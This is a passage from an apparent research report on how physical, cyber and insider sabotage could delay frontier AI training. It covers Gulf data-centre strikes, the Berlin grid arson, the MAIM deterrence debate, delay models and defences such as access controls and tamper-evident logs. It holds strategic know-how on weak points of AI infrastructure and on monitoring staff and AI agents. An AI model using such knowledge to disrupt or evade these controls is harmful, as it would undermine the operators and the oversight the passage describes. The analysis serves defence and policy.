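Neither region was back to normal 198 days after the first strikes, and AWS had not said when either would be. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) described the same situation in late October. The repair time for these sites is therefore at least six and a half months.

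That figure does not apply directly to a single act of sabotage in a country at peace, because the fighting continued for months and did further damage. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media claimed they had destroyed it. Engineers can't safely rebuild a site that may be hit again, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main shipping route into the Gulf.

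Amazon may also have had little reason to hurry. Most of its customers had moved elsewhere, and new equipment installed in the Gulf could be lost in another attack. A lack of money was probably not the obstacle, since Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

However, these were general cloud data centres. A large AI cluster uses costlier chips, packs them more closely together, and needs far more power and cooling in one place, so it could take longer to replace.

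### Why nearby backups failed

AWS designed its zones so that if a fire or power cut disables one, customers who have spread their work across several can carry on in the others. This works well as long as failures are independent.

Suppose that each of three zones has a probability p of a long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the probability that at least two zones have one is about 3p². If a single event, such as an air raid, could also disable several zones together, with probability q, the total is roughly

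P ≈ 3p² + q

If p is 1 per cent and there is no shared threat, P is about 0.03 per cent, or once in more than 3,000 years. If q is also 1 per cent, P rises to about 1.03 per cent, about 34 times as high. More reliable equipment lowers p but not q, which only distance or protection against the attack itself can reduce.

This is roughly what happened in the Gulf, where AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup across zones could withstand. Customers with copies in other regions did much better, and Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most could resume work elsewhere.

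Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, points out that data residency laws require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country. These organisations had to wait because they could not legally move it abroad.

A developer can easily copy a model during training, since even a frontier model's weights take up only terabytes. If the developer sent a checkpoint to another region every day, it would lose at most a day's training if the site burned down. The copy has to be far away, because checkpoints held in the memory of neighbouring machines, like ByteDance's, would be useless if the whole building lost power or caught fire.

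What the developer can't copy is the cluster. Suppose a run has w days left when it loses its site, repairs would take R days, and the developer has a second cluster with a fraction f as many chips. If the run moves there and its speed falls in proportion, then

delay = min(R, w × (1/f − 1))

If an attack disables a cluster with 30 days of training left and repairs take 198 days, moving the training to a second cluster half the size delays it by 30 days. Moving it to a cluster a fifth of the size delays it by 120 days. Waiting for repairs is faster only if the second cluster has less than about 13 per cent of the original's chips.

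A developer with several large sites could therefore save its most important run by moving it to a second cluster, although this would disrupt that cluster's existing work. A smaller company that rents one cluster would have to find another while chips are in high demand. The head of one Amazon partner told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity has become.

If the 16,000 chips in the earlier hypothetical run were out of use for 198 days, the lost computing time would be worth about $152 million, roughly 20 times the cost of causing hundreds of extra crashes. But an attacker who destroys a site can't pass it off as an ordinary fault, and may face prosecution or, if the attacker is a state, retaliation.

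### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. OpenAI and Oracle are among the companies involved in the project. The cluster should eventually draw 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion, and it is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus.

Iran had not carried out the threat by June. Reports from September and October describe continuing construction and don't mention a strike on the site. Khazna, the company building the data centres, still expected the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, that would power well over 100,000 chips. But the danger has not passed, as in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the region against giving money, land or energy to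 AI firms that he accused of helping Iran's enemies.

The plans for the rest of the campus seem to have changed. In Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, four of the six people cited as familiar with the project said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule.

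Spreading out data centres could slow training. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* argues that longer distances between chips would mean less useful computing for the same money and a later, more expensive project. This is a real drawback if one run has to cover several sites, but a single 1-gigawatt site could hold several hundred thousand chips, enough for a very large run. Google has also shown with Gemini 2.5 that a run can cover several data centres without losing much time.

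It is harder to tell whether the threat has delayed any computing. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September, more than a year after the campus was announced. Both the war and ordinary commercial disagreements may have contributed. Tahir Gok, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that many of the region's construction delays come from equipment shortages caused by the worldwide rush to build data centres. He also said that some developers' boards have become more cautious about investing in the Middle East.

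Other companies are still investing. Microsoft announced in September that it would spend more than $10 billion on technology in the Gulf by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new. There is fairly good evidence that threats have raised costs, since insurance has become much more expensive and protection costs money, but only weak evidence that they have slowed AI development.

### Arson on Berlin's power lines

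Attackers can stop a data centre's work without reaching the site if they cut off its electricity. Arsonists attacked Berlin's power network twice in less than four months, and people claiming responsibility for each attack mentioned AI.

In September 2025 an arson attack on power lines in south-east Berlin cut off about 50,000 households and businesses, some for around 60 hours. An anonymous statement said the target was the technology park in Adlershof, and listed AI among the industries there, along with robotics, space and arms.

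The second attack, a fire in January 2026, cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west, some for more than four days. A statement in the name of the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) presented the fire mainly as an attack on the fossil-fuel industry, but also criticised the amount of electricity AI data centres use.

Neither attack is known to have interrupted the training of a frontier model. Most of the people who lost power had no connection to AI, and some went without heating in winter. A four-day power cut would cost the hypothetical 16,000-chip run about $3 million if the site had no other supply. The delay would be short because grid operators keep crews and cable ready to repair broken lines, and the site would still have its chips when the power returned.

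The fires show that some activists will damage infrastructure partly because of AI. But the statements are the attackers' own accounts of their motives, and they mix complaints about AI with older ones about weapons and energy.

### What two expert reviews examined

Expert reviews of data-centre security cover a wider range of threats than the public incidents do, but their claims are harder to check. The most alarming estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. The report claims that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

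If the data centre has a useful life of five years, each day of it costs the owner about $1.1 million. A six-month outage would therefore waste about $200 million, and a year-long one about $400 million. These losses would be 10,000 and 20,000 times what the attacker spent.

Readers can't test the claim because Harris and Harris redacted the method. That was probably the responsible choice, since a working description would help attackers. They also randomised the length of every redacted passage, which hides how much is missing. Nobody outside the project can judge whether guards would stop the attack, whether it would work at more than one site or whether a cheap repair would prevent it.

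The Gulf strikes make a shutdown of six months or more look plausible, but they don't show that somebody with $20,000 could cause one at a guarded site in the United States. An armed force caused the damage in the Gulf during a war and then attacked again. The drones may have been cheap, but the reports don't include their price, and Iran also needed a military organisation to launch them.

Harris and Harris spent a year on their investigation and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, former special-forces soldiers and executives who design and build data centres. They also visited large cloud companies' data centres with some of the former soldiers. The visits gave them direct evidence about those sites, but readers have to rely on their judgement of it.

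Many of their wider claims come from interviews. They write that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer, and cite public cases of spying as support. These cases make the claim more believable but don't establish it for every company, and they concern theft more than delay.

One of Harris and Harris's scenarios involves delay. National-security professionals told them that China might wait until an American developer was close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task). It would then steal what it needed to catch up and quietly sabotage the developer's further work while Chinese companies finished the project. Even a short delay would help, because China would already have the technology. The interviewees considered this a very real possibility, but Harris and Harris don't describe a case in which it has happened.

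*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has a narrower scope. It covers decisions that companies make when they plan, build and run AI data centres, but not the security of the software and staff that develop models. It draws on interviews and advice from 21 experts in computer and hardware security. They were well placed to explain technical weaknesses, but a group that small can't provide reliable figures on how often attacks happen.

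IAPS gives priority to threats that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's resources, and fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. It lists three neglected kinds of attack. Two of them, reading secrets from the signals that hardware gives off and copying a model's weights out of the building, mainly threaten secrecy. The third, tampering with equipment before the operator installs it, could also be used to cause breakdowns.

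Drones and fires are not on the list, but IAPS was looking for problems that others had overlooked, so it may still consider them dangerous. It warns that data centres outside the West will be especially vulnerable to attack, and the Gulf strikes are consistent with that.

Both reviews raise concerns about components made in China. IAPS points out that depending on them creates two dangers, because someone could tamper with a part before delivery or China could stop supplying it. A supply cutoff would delay any data centre that needs the part to finish construction or recover from a breakdown, even though nobody had damaged anything.

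A tampered part could also be expensive even if it never failed. An operator who found one might stop trusting other parts from the same factory and replace them all. If that factory was the main supplier, the replacements would have to come from somewhere else, possibly after a long wait. Neither review shows that this has happened at an AI data centre. IAPS wants governments to shift production to more trusted countries, which Harris and Harris expect to take years.

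### Why the wait for equipment can matter most

A damaged data centre can't return to full operation until its last essential part arrives. If engineers order everything at once and do the other repairs while they wait, the time out of action is roughly

T = (longest wait for any essential part) + (time to install and test it)

Suppose repairing a data centre's building takes three months, new servers take four, and a piece of heavy electrical equipment that has to be made to order takes 12. If all three proceed at the same time and installation and testing then take another month, the site reopens after 13 months. Repairing the building twice as fast would not change that, but having a spare piece of the electrical equipment would cut the total to five months, even if that equipment accounted for only a tiny share of the cost of the damage.

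The price of the damage is a poor guide to the delay. A fire that ruins $50 million of servers may cause a shorter delay than one that ruins a single part with a long waiting list. Harris and Harris write that lead times for essential infrastructure are "measured in years". They don't mean that every part takes that long, and a company may be able to get a part sooner by paying more or by taking equipment from a site it is still building, although taking equipment only moves the delay to that site.

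EnterpriseAM describes keeping spare parts as one form of protection. Whether a spare is worth the money depends mainly on how likely the operator thinks an attack or accident is. In the example above, the spare saves eight months, which is worth about $270 million to the owner of a $2 billion data centre. If the chance of needing it is 1 per cent a year, the spare is worth up to about $2.7 million a year. It also has to be stored away from the original, so that one fire doesn't destroy both.

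Protection against the attack itself ranges from relatively cheap nets and jamming equipment to missile defences and underground halls. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told EnterpriseAM that such measures make the economics of building in the Gulf more uncertain. Before the war, he had criticised American companies for building AI data centres there, so he is not neutral, but the cost is hard to dispute. Security standards for AI data centres, which IAPS also proposes, would at least let operators plan for this cost before construction, when changes are cheaper.

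Waiting times for replacement units would grow if an attacker damaged many sites at once. Suppose a factory can make two units a month beyond its existing orders. If 20 damaged sites each needed one, the last would wait about ten months longer than if it were the only site damaged. Attacks on a whole country's computing could therefore cause longer delays than the repair time for a single building would suggest.

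## Models of how long sabotage could delay an AI project

A developer that loses one data centre may have others, and a country that loses many can build more. How long an attack would delay a whole project therefore depends on how the victim would respond. No one has attacked a frontier project on this scale, so estimates of the delay come from models. Much of this work examines whether states could stop one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

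### The argument for deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing to build superintelligence. They call this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. A state that controlled a superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and if every state knows this, none should try to race ahead.

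They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress in a year, so a small lead could quickly become a huge one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that would begin with states spying on a project. States might then sabotage it covertly, by interfering with training runs or making machines fail more often. Later steps would be open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

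For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals must be able to see what a project is doing and damage it, and the state running the project must believe that they would. The paper explains how states might do the damage but doesn't estimate how many months each kind of attack would delay a project, which probably varies enormously. Much of the covert sabotage it describes would make the victim's model worse rather than delay it. Extra breakdowns would probably delay a large training run by days rather than months, and few governments would abandon superintelligence to avoid such a short delay.

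Fear of an attack could cause a longer delay than a covert attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, adding several years, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. A state that buried its data centres would lose that time even if nobody attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke each response, and building data centres far from cities.

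### How lost chips become lost time

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every D years, and a project needs m times as many chips as the country has today. If an attacker destroys a share x of today's chips but new ones keep arriving on schedule, then

delay = D × log₂(1 + x/m)

This example uses a doubling time of one year, chosen only for illustration. If the attack comes two years before the project would have enough chips, m is 4. Destroying half of the existing chips delays the project by two months, and destroying 90 per cent delays it by three and a half. These delays are short because the country was going to buy most of the chips it needed after the date of the attack anyway. If the attack comes on the day the project has enough chips, m is 1, and destroying 90 per cent delays the project by 11 months.

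A public simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing uses more detailed inputs and reaches a similar conclusion. It sets a target for "effective computing", the amount of physical computing multiplied by software efficiency. It estimates each country's computing over time from chip supply forecasts and data on existing clusters. Another model predicts how fast software improves, which depends partly on how much computing researchers can use. The simulation then removes the chips lost in an attack and measures how much later the country reaches its target.

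In the lightest scenarios, the attacker destroys the largest data centres or disrupts chip production, but not both. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of existing computing capacity has little lasting effect, because the country adds more capacity each year than it did the year before. Disrupting production can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early. By the time there is clear evidence that a project is close to superintelligence, the country already has most of the chips it needs.

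A more severe scenario combines the two attacks, which keeps them effective until later in the project. In the most severe scenario, the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of new computing capacity every month, indefinitely. Even then, no attack in the last year of a project delayed it by more than three years. Earlier attacks could cause longer delays, and the simulation's author suggests one to five years as a rough range.

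These would be acts of war against dozens of well-guarded sites in a nuclear-armed country. They are at the upper end of what sabotage might do, and a hacker or a dissatisfied employee could do far less.

### What the three-year limit depends on

The formula above can be extended to test the simulation's main assumptions. Let y be the share of new chips that the country loses, and let software efficiency double s times a year. If the attack comes on the day that the project would have had just enough computing, it catches up after t years, where

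[(1 − x) + (1 − y)(2^t − 1)] × 2^(s × t) = 1

The first bracket is the number of chips the country has divided by the number it had before the attack, and the last term is the improvement in software. The delays below again assume that the stock of chips would double every year without an attack.

| What the country loses | Delay with no software progress | Delay if software efficiency doubles every year |
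| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of existing chips | 7 months | 4 months |
| 90% of existing chips | 11 months | 8 months |
| 90% of existing chips and 90% of chip production | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| The same, plus 90% of the chips it still manages to make | 6.5 years | 2.7 years |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a three-year limit depends heavily on software progress. In the last row, a project would fall more than six years behind with no software progress, and four years behind if efficiency doubled every two years.

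The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for the victim, because it assumes that software improves at the usual pace even when researchers have hardly any chips for experiments. The simulation accounts for the effect of this shortage, but it also assumes that AI will dramatically speed up AI research as the project nears its goal. If that doesn't happen, the heaviest attacks could delay a project for much longer than three years.

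Another assumption is that the victim keeps building as planned. After an enemy destroyed one data centre, investors and insurers might be unwilling to pay for another, and the government would have to replace their money. If construction fell by half, the 11-month delay in the table would grow to about 18 months.

A government could also shorten the delay by taking over the surviving chips and giving most of them to its leading developer. The simulation assumes that the developer would receive nine-tenths of them. If the developer normally uses a quarter of the country's chips and an attack destroys half of them, it would then have 45 per cent of the original stock, nearly twice what it had before. It would have fewer chips than before only if the attack destroyed more than about 72 per cent. In the simulation, pooling chips this way almost cancels out the effect of the combined attack on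 data centres and production, and after some lighter attacks the leading project does better than it would have in peacetime.

That is probably too optimistic, because surviving chips of different types at different owners' sites would be hard to use together in a single training run. Pooling would also take chips from every other developer and from customers, so the country would still bear the loss even if its most important project finished on time.

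The simulation counts only computing, so it leaves out any time a developer would need to check its code and checkpoints after an attack.

### Electricity, water and people

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) covers a wider range of losses but doesn't quantify them. Its model is a diagram of causes and effects. As a country develops more AI, it runs short of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled staff. It invests in whatever is scarce, and the new supply arrives after a delay. A rival goes through the same cycle, and each country can try to increase its own resources or reduce the other's, by force or through cyberattacks, economic pressure and propaganda.

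The effect of a loss depends on which resource limits the country's computing. Imagine a country with enough chips for 100 units of computing but only enough electricity for 80. Losing a fifth of its chips would not reduce its computing at first, whereas losing a fifth of its electricity would cut it to 64 units. A model that counts only chips would overstate the effect of the first loss and leave out the effect of the second.

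A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also suggests that electricity deserves attention. In the model, how soon a data centre starts running affects the owner's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. The model covers delays from slow permits and grid connections, but sabotage that delayed the opening would cost the owner similar income.

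Clancy and Naugle also discuss ways to slow a rival without damaging anything. A state could secretly stir up local opposition to data centres, or to the electricity and water projects that supply them. Many residents oppose these projects anyway, so it would be very hard to tell how much of the delay the campaign had caused.

Their model can't yet estimate how long an attack would delay a project because it has no simulation behind it. They describe it as preliminary and plan to build a quantitative version. For now, they have left out data poisoning, tampering with the chip supply, and improvements that let developers train models with less computing. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* calls poisoning a low-cost method of sabotage, but the model doesn't test this claim.

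Clancy and Naugle's model leaves out better training methods, and this omission matters most when comparing it with the computing simulation. They expect a country's AI capabilities to level off when it runs short of resources, so an attack on those resources could hold it back permanently. In the simulation, better software eventually makes up for the missing chips.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

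If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, argue that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, also doubts that an attack would do enough harm to deter a state set on racing. The simulation strengthens their case because a state that carried on despite an attack might still finish its project a year or two late.

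Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and if it rejected inspections, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government would press on whatever the consequences. In their view, MAIM only has to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement. A delay of two or three years might be enough, though this is a more modest aim than keeping every state from racing.

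The delay an attacker needs also depends on how close the race is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and doubt that either country would gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, a state six months behind could gain a great deal by delaying the leader for eight months, provided the leader didn't retaliate in kind. That delay would be far too short to stop superintelligence, but it could let the trailing state build it first.

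Rivals also have to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to be hard, because developers could hide data centres or spread training among many sites. Even if rivals could see a project, they might not know how dangerous its AI was. A country could also advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warns that a sudden breakthrough could take rivals by surprise.

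Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. That is a fair defence of their proposals for inspections, but it doesn't show that rivals can see well enough today for the threat of sabotage to work. They do point out that most AI companies have lax security, which makes spying easier.

They propose treating an intelligence recursion as the point at which sabotage would be justified. Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most forecasts. They add that the threshold needn't be exact. Their example is that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies.

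That example also supports their critics. Wildeford and Delaney cite an American nuclear policy document from 2018 to argue that China could hardly threaten a damaging cyberattack on an American AI project without risking nuclear war. If the nuclear threat is strong enough to protect the power grid, it might protect data centres too, and then nobody would believe China's threat. Hendrycks and Khoja don't resolve this, but stress that a saboteur is trying to stop a project rather than punish an earlier attack, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This may be true of covert sabotage, but a state would find it harder to deny launching missiles, and the longest delays in the simulation come from large physical attacks.

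Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence, arguing that the coercive state is the one trying to dominate everyone else with superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments consider training AI normal and bombing data centres outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger.

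A dispute in September 2026 suggests that attitudes have not yet changed much. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on what the United States could do if China were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he wrote that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and called bombing the most dangerous option. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, calling talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noting that both countries have nuclear weapons. The article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, but nothing in it suggests that China would accept an attack as legitimate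 self-defence.

### What happened after Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The comparison is useful because international inspectors regularly visited the plant and counted its machines, but experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost.

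The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin at very high speed. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. It also reported that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical, because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

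Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Stuxnet's effect had been small. She considered the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposedly destroying its centrifuges. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

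The number of broken machines doesn't explain the longer estimate of 18 months or more. If all 9,000 centrifuges had been in use, Iran would have lost about six weeks of production by going without 1,000 of them for a whole year. The rest of the delay would have to come mainly from something else, such as time spent looking for the cause or delays in installing new centrifuges. Inspectors can't determine how many centrifuges Iran would have installed without Stuxnet.

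Iran's centrifuges were also unreliable. Under normal conditions the plant might have had to replace about a tenth of them each year, so some of the 1,000 would probably have failed anyway. International sanctions made parts harder to obtain at the same time, and their effect is difficult to separate from the worm's. The people who knew most about the operation had reasons to exaggerate its success, and Iran had reasons to play it down.

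The estimated delay also depends on how progress is measured. Iran could have lost centrifuges but produced more enriched uranium if the remaining ones worked better. It could also have produced uranium on schedule and still fallen behind its plans for expansion. Similarly, an AI developer might release its next model on time after an attack but complete fewer experiments for the model after that.

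Stuxnet did not end Iran's enrichment programme, however long it delayed it. In June 2025, 15 years after researchers discovered the worm, the United States bombed Natanz and two other Iranian nuclear sites. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a parallel to MAIM, and it shows that a state may be willing to sabotage a rival's project repeatedly. It also suggests that a single act of covert sabotage may delay a project for only a limited time. After a failed or discovered attack, the victim knows more about its own weaknesses, and the next saboteur may have to find another way in.

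## Defences that developers and their suppliers document

Most defences against delay are ordinary security measures, such as limiting who can change a training job and keeping a record of what they did. Developers publicly describe many such measures, but usually as protection against theft or misuse of the model, and the measures vary in how much they help prevent delay.

### What Anthropic has done and what it has promised

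Anthropic publishes dated security goals and records whether it meets them, so outsiders can distinguish its plans from the measures in force. It keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles increasingly dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). The history includes an October 2024 list of planned security controls, many of which the company said it already had. The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), which the company revised on 19 October 2026, sets newer goals. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) adds older goals and projects that the company considered.

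| Measure | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Two-person approval for access to weights, code review, a software inventory, central security logs and an insider programme | Planned in October 2024, with many of the listed controls already in place |
| Digital signatures on the output of models used inside the company | In force by October 2026 |
| Isolated computing environments | Prototypes built, with first use for running models planned "in the near future" |
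| Central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour | Promised by 1 January 2027 |
| Most of a list of improvements to protect weights and training | Promised by 1 July 2027 |
| Continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles | Considered as a research project, but Anthropic chose two others |

The 2024 list was a non-binding plan and doesn't show which controls already existed. Most of the listed controls are probably in force now, because Anthropic has since put into effect the security standard it was preparing for, though it calls that step "part of an ongoing process". Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking those details.

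In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of its work on isolated environments by four and a half months to put the resources into the broader list of improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Cutting research systems off from other networks would make them much harder to sabotage, but it would also slow everyday work. Anthropic built the prototypes mainly to measure how much.

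Anthropic distinguishes the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

### Controls on people, code and data

The easiest way to sabotage a colleague's training job is to log in and stop it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to the systems that develop, train or run a frontier model. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic says even small developers can do this. In its 2024 list, Anthropic applies the rule mainly to the model's weights. That helps against theft, but an insider can stall a job without accessing the weights.

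The rule delays work while engineers wait for approval. The hypothetical run on 16,000 chips costs $32,000 an hour, so if it has stopped and an engineer waits 20 minutes for approval to repair it, the developer loses about $11,000. That would rarely happen on a well-automated run like Llama 3's. The rule would burden research teams more, because they start and change small jobs all day. They also have good reason to want it, since the ByteDance interference took place in a research team.

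Two-person approval of code changes makes it harder to slip in something that crashes or slows a run. Suppose reviewers spot a share r of harmful changes. The chance that k separate changes all get through is

P = (1 − r)^k

If reviewers spot only one harmful change in five, a saboteur has an 80 per cent chance of getting a single change through, but only about an 11 per cent chance of getting all of ten changes through. Review is therefore much better at stopping repeated interference than at stopping one well-hidden slowdown. Reviewing colleagues' work for half an hour a day takes about 6 per cent of each engineer's time, although most software companies already review important code for other reasons.

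Logs don't stop an attack, but they can shorten it. They can also save the developer from repeating work as a precaution, because engineers who know when an intruder first got in can trust the checkpoints saved before then. An intruder will want to erase the evidence, so each log entry can include a fingerprint of everything before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

H is a formula that turns any data into a short code, or fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the data gives a different fingerprint. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint, and a copy of the latest one kept elsewhere will expose the alteration. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite.

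Someone still has to read the logs, as the ByteDance case showed. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its records would address this need, but it could be expensive, judging by the extra hardware for OpenAI's new monitoring.

Pinning software means installing one exact version that the developer has already checked, instead of whatever is newest. It mainly prevents the emergency clean-up that follows a malicious release. The bad versions of LiteLLM were available for a few hours at most, so a three-day wait before installing anything new would have kept them out. The wait only works if somebody else installs the new version sooner and notices the problem. It also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a quick way to approve exceptions.

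Digital signatures show which supplier released a package, but they are little help if attackers have stolen that supplier's keys. Anthropic's 2024 list goes further and requires every package to carry information about its origin. If that information includes how the package was built, it can reveal that someone bypassed the supplier's normal process to upload it.

Records of where training data came from are probably the cheapest defence against repeating weeks of training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection date of each web document, the model used to generate each synthetic one, and every filter or edit the developer applied. A developer would also need to record when each document entered training. Suppose the developer learns on day 30 of the hypothetical run that one vendor's files are suspect. If the records show that those files first entered training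 on day 25, the developer can go back five days instead of 30, which saves about $19 million.

At 200 bytes per document, the records for a training mix the size of Olmo 3's would take up little more than a terabyte. Most of the cost is engineering time, because developers have to preserve the records every time they merge, clean or shuffle the data.

Comparison runs are more expensive. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could check it, and to save a copy of the model at every step. They recognise that so many copies would probably overwhelm the storage. Suppose each copy takes up 5 terabytes, storage costs $20 per terabyte a month and a 60-day run has a million steps. Keeping every copy would cost $100 million a month, more than twice the price of the run.

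The developer could instead choose 3,000 steps at random, keep the choice secret and save a copy before each one, which would cost about $300,000 a month. Repeating those steps on trusted machines would use 0.3 per cent of the run's computing and cost about $140,000. If somebody had tampered with one step in a thousand, the developer would have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one affected step. Timing the repeated steps would also show whether the cluster was running more slowly than it should.

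### Insider programmes

Insider-threat programmes usually combine pre-employment checks, training, ways to report concerns, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. They could reduce any kind of loss an employee can cause, including destroyed equipment.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. The surveys count only detected breaches, but the figure suggests that guards and fences aren't enough. The report also points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

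Monitoring produces many false alarms for each real one because saboteurs are rare. Suppose a company of 2,000 people has one saboteur, and each month its monitoring software has a 50 per cent chance of flagging the saboteur and a 1 per cent chance of flagging anyone else. In an average month it flags about 20 innocent people, and about one in 41 of those it flags is guilty. Investigating innocent people takes time and may damage trust, which could make staff less willing to report real concerns.

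Dividing up knowledge can also limit what one insider can do. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that different teams work on different parts of the data filters, so that few people understand the whole system. They warn that this lowers productivity, might produce worse filters and gives more power to the few who see everything.

In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard, ASL-3, to protect against sophisticated insiders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the February 2026 version of the policy does require protection against insiders, and recommends that the industry extend it to chief executives. Including them makes sense for preventing theft or secret changes to a model, because executives can often override security controls. It matters less for preventing delay, since a chief executive has little reason to delay the company's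 own model. An unhappy engineer who runs training jobs is a more likely saboteur.

AI agents that can change code or start jobs need the same limits as staff. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) recommends allowing each agent only the actions its task requires, though this makes the agent less useful for other work.

### What suppliers can do

A developer can't enforce these rules inside another company, so it also depends on its suppliers' defences. Cloud operators divide each machine with software to keep one customer from slowing another's job, or rent out whole machines and network links at a higher price. The operator's own employees are harder to guard against. Amazon designed its current servers so that its staff can't log in and read customers' data. This protects secrets, but staff could still interrupt a customer's job, because an operator must be able to switch a machine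 off for repairs.

Hardware attestation lets a customer check that nobody has tampered with a chip's built-in software. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs that fingerprint with the key. The customer compares the fingerprint with the one the maker published. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can do this.

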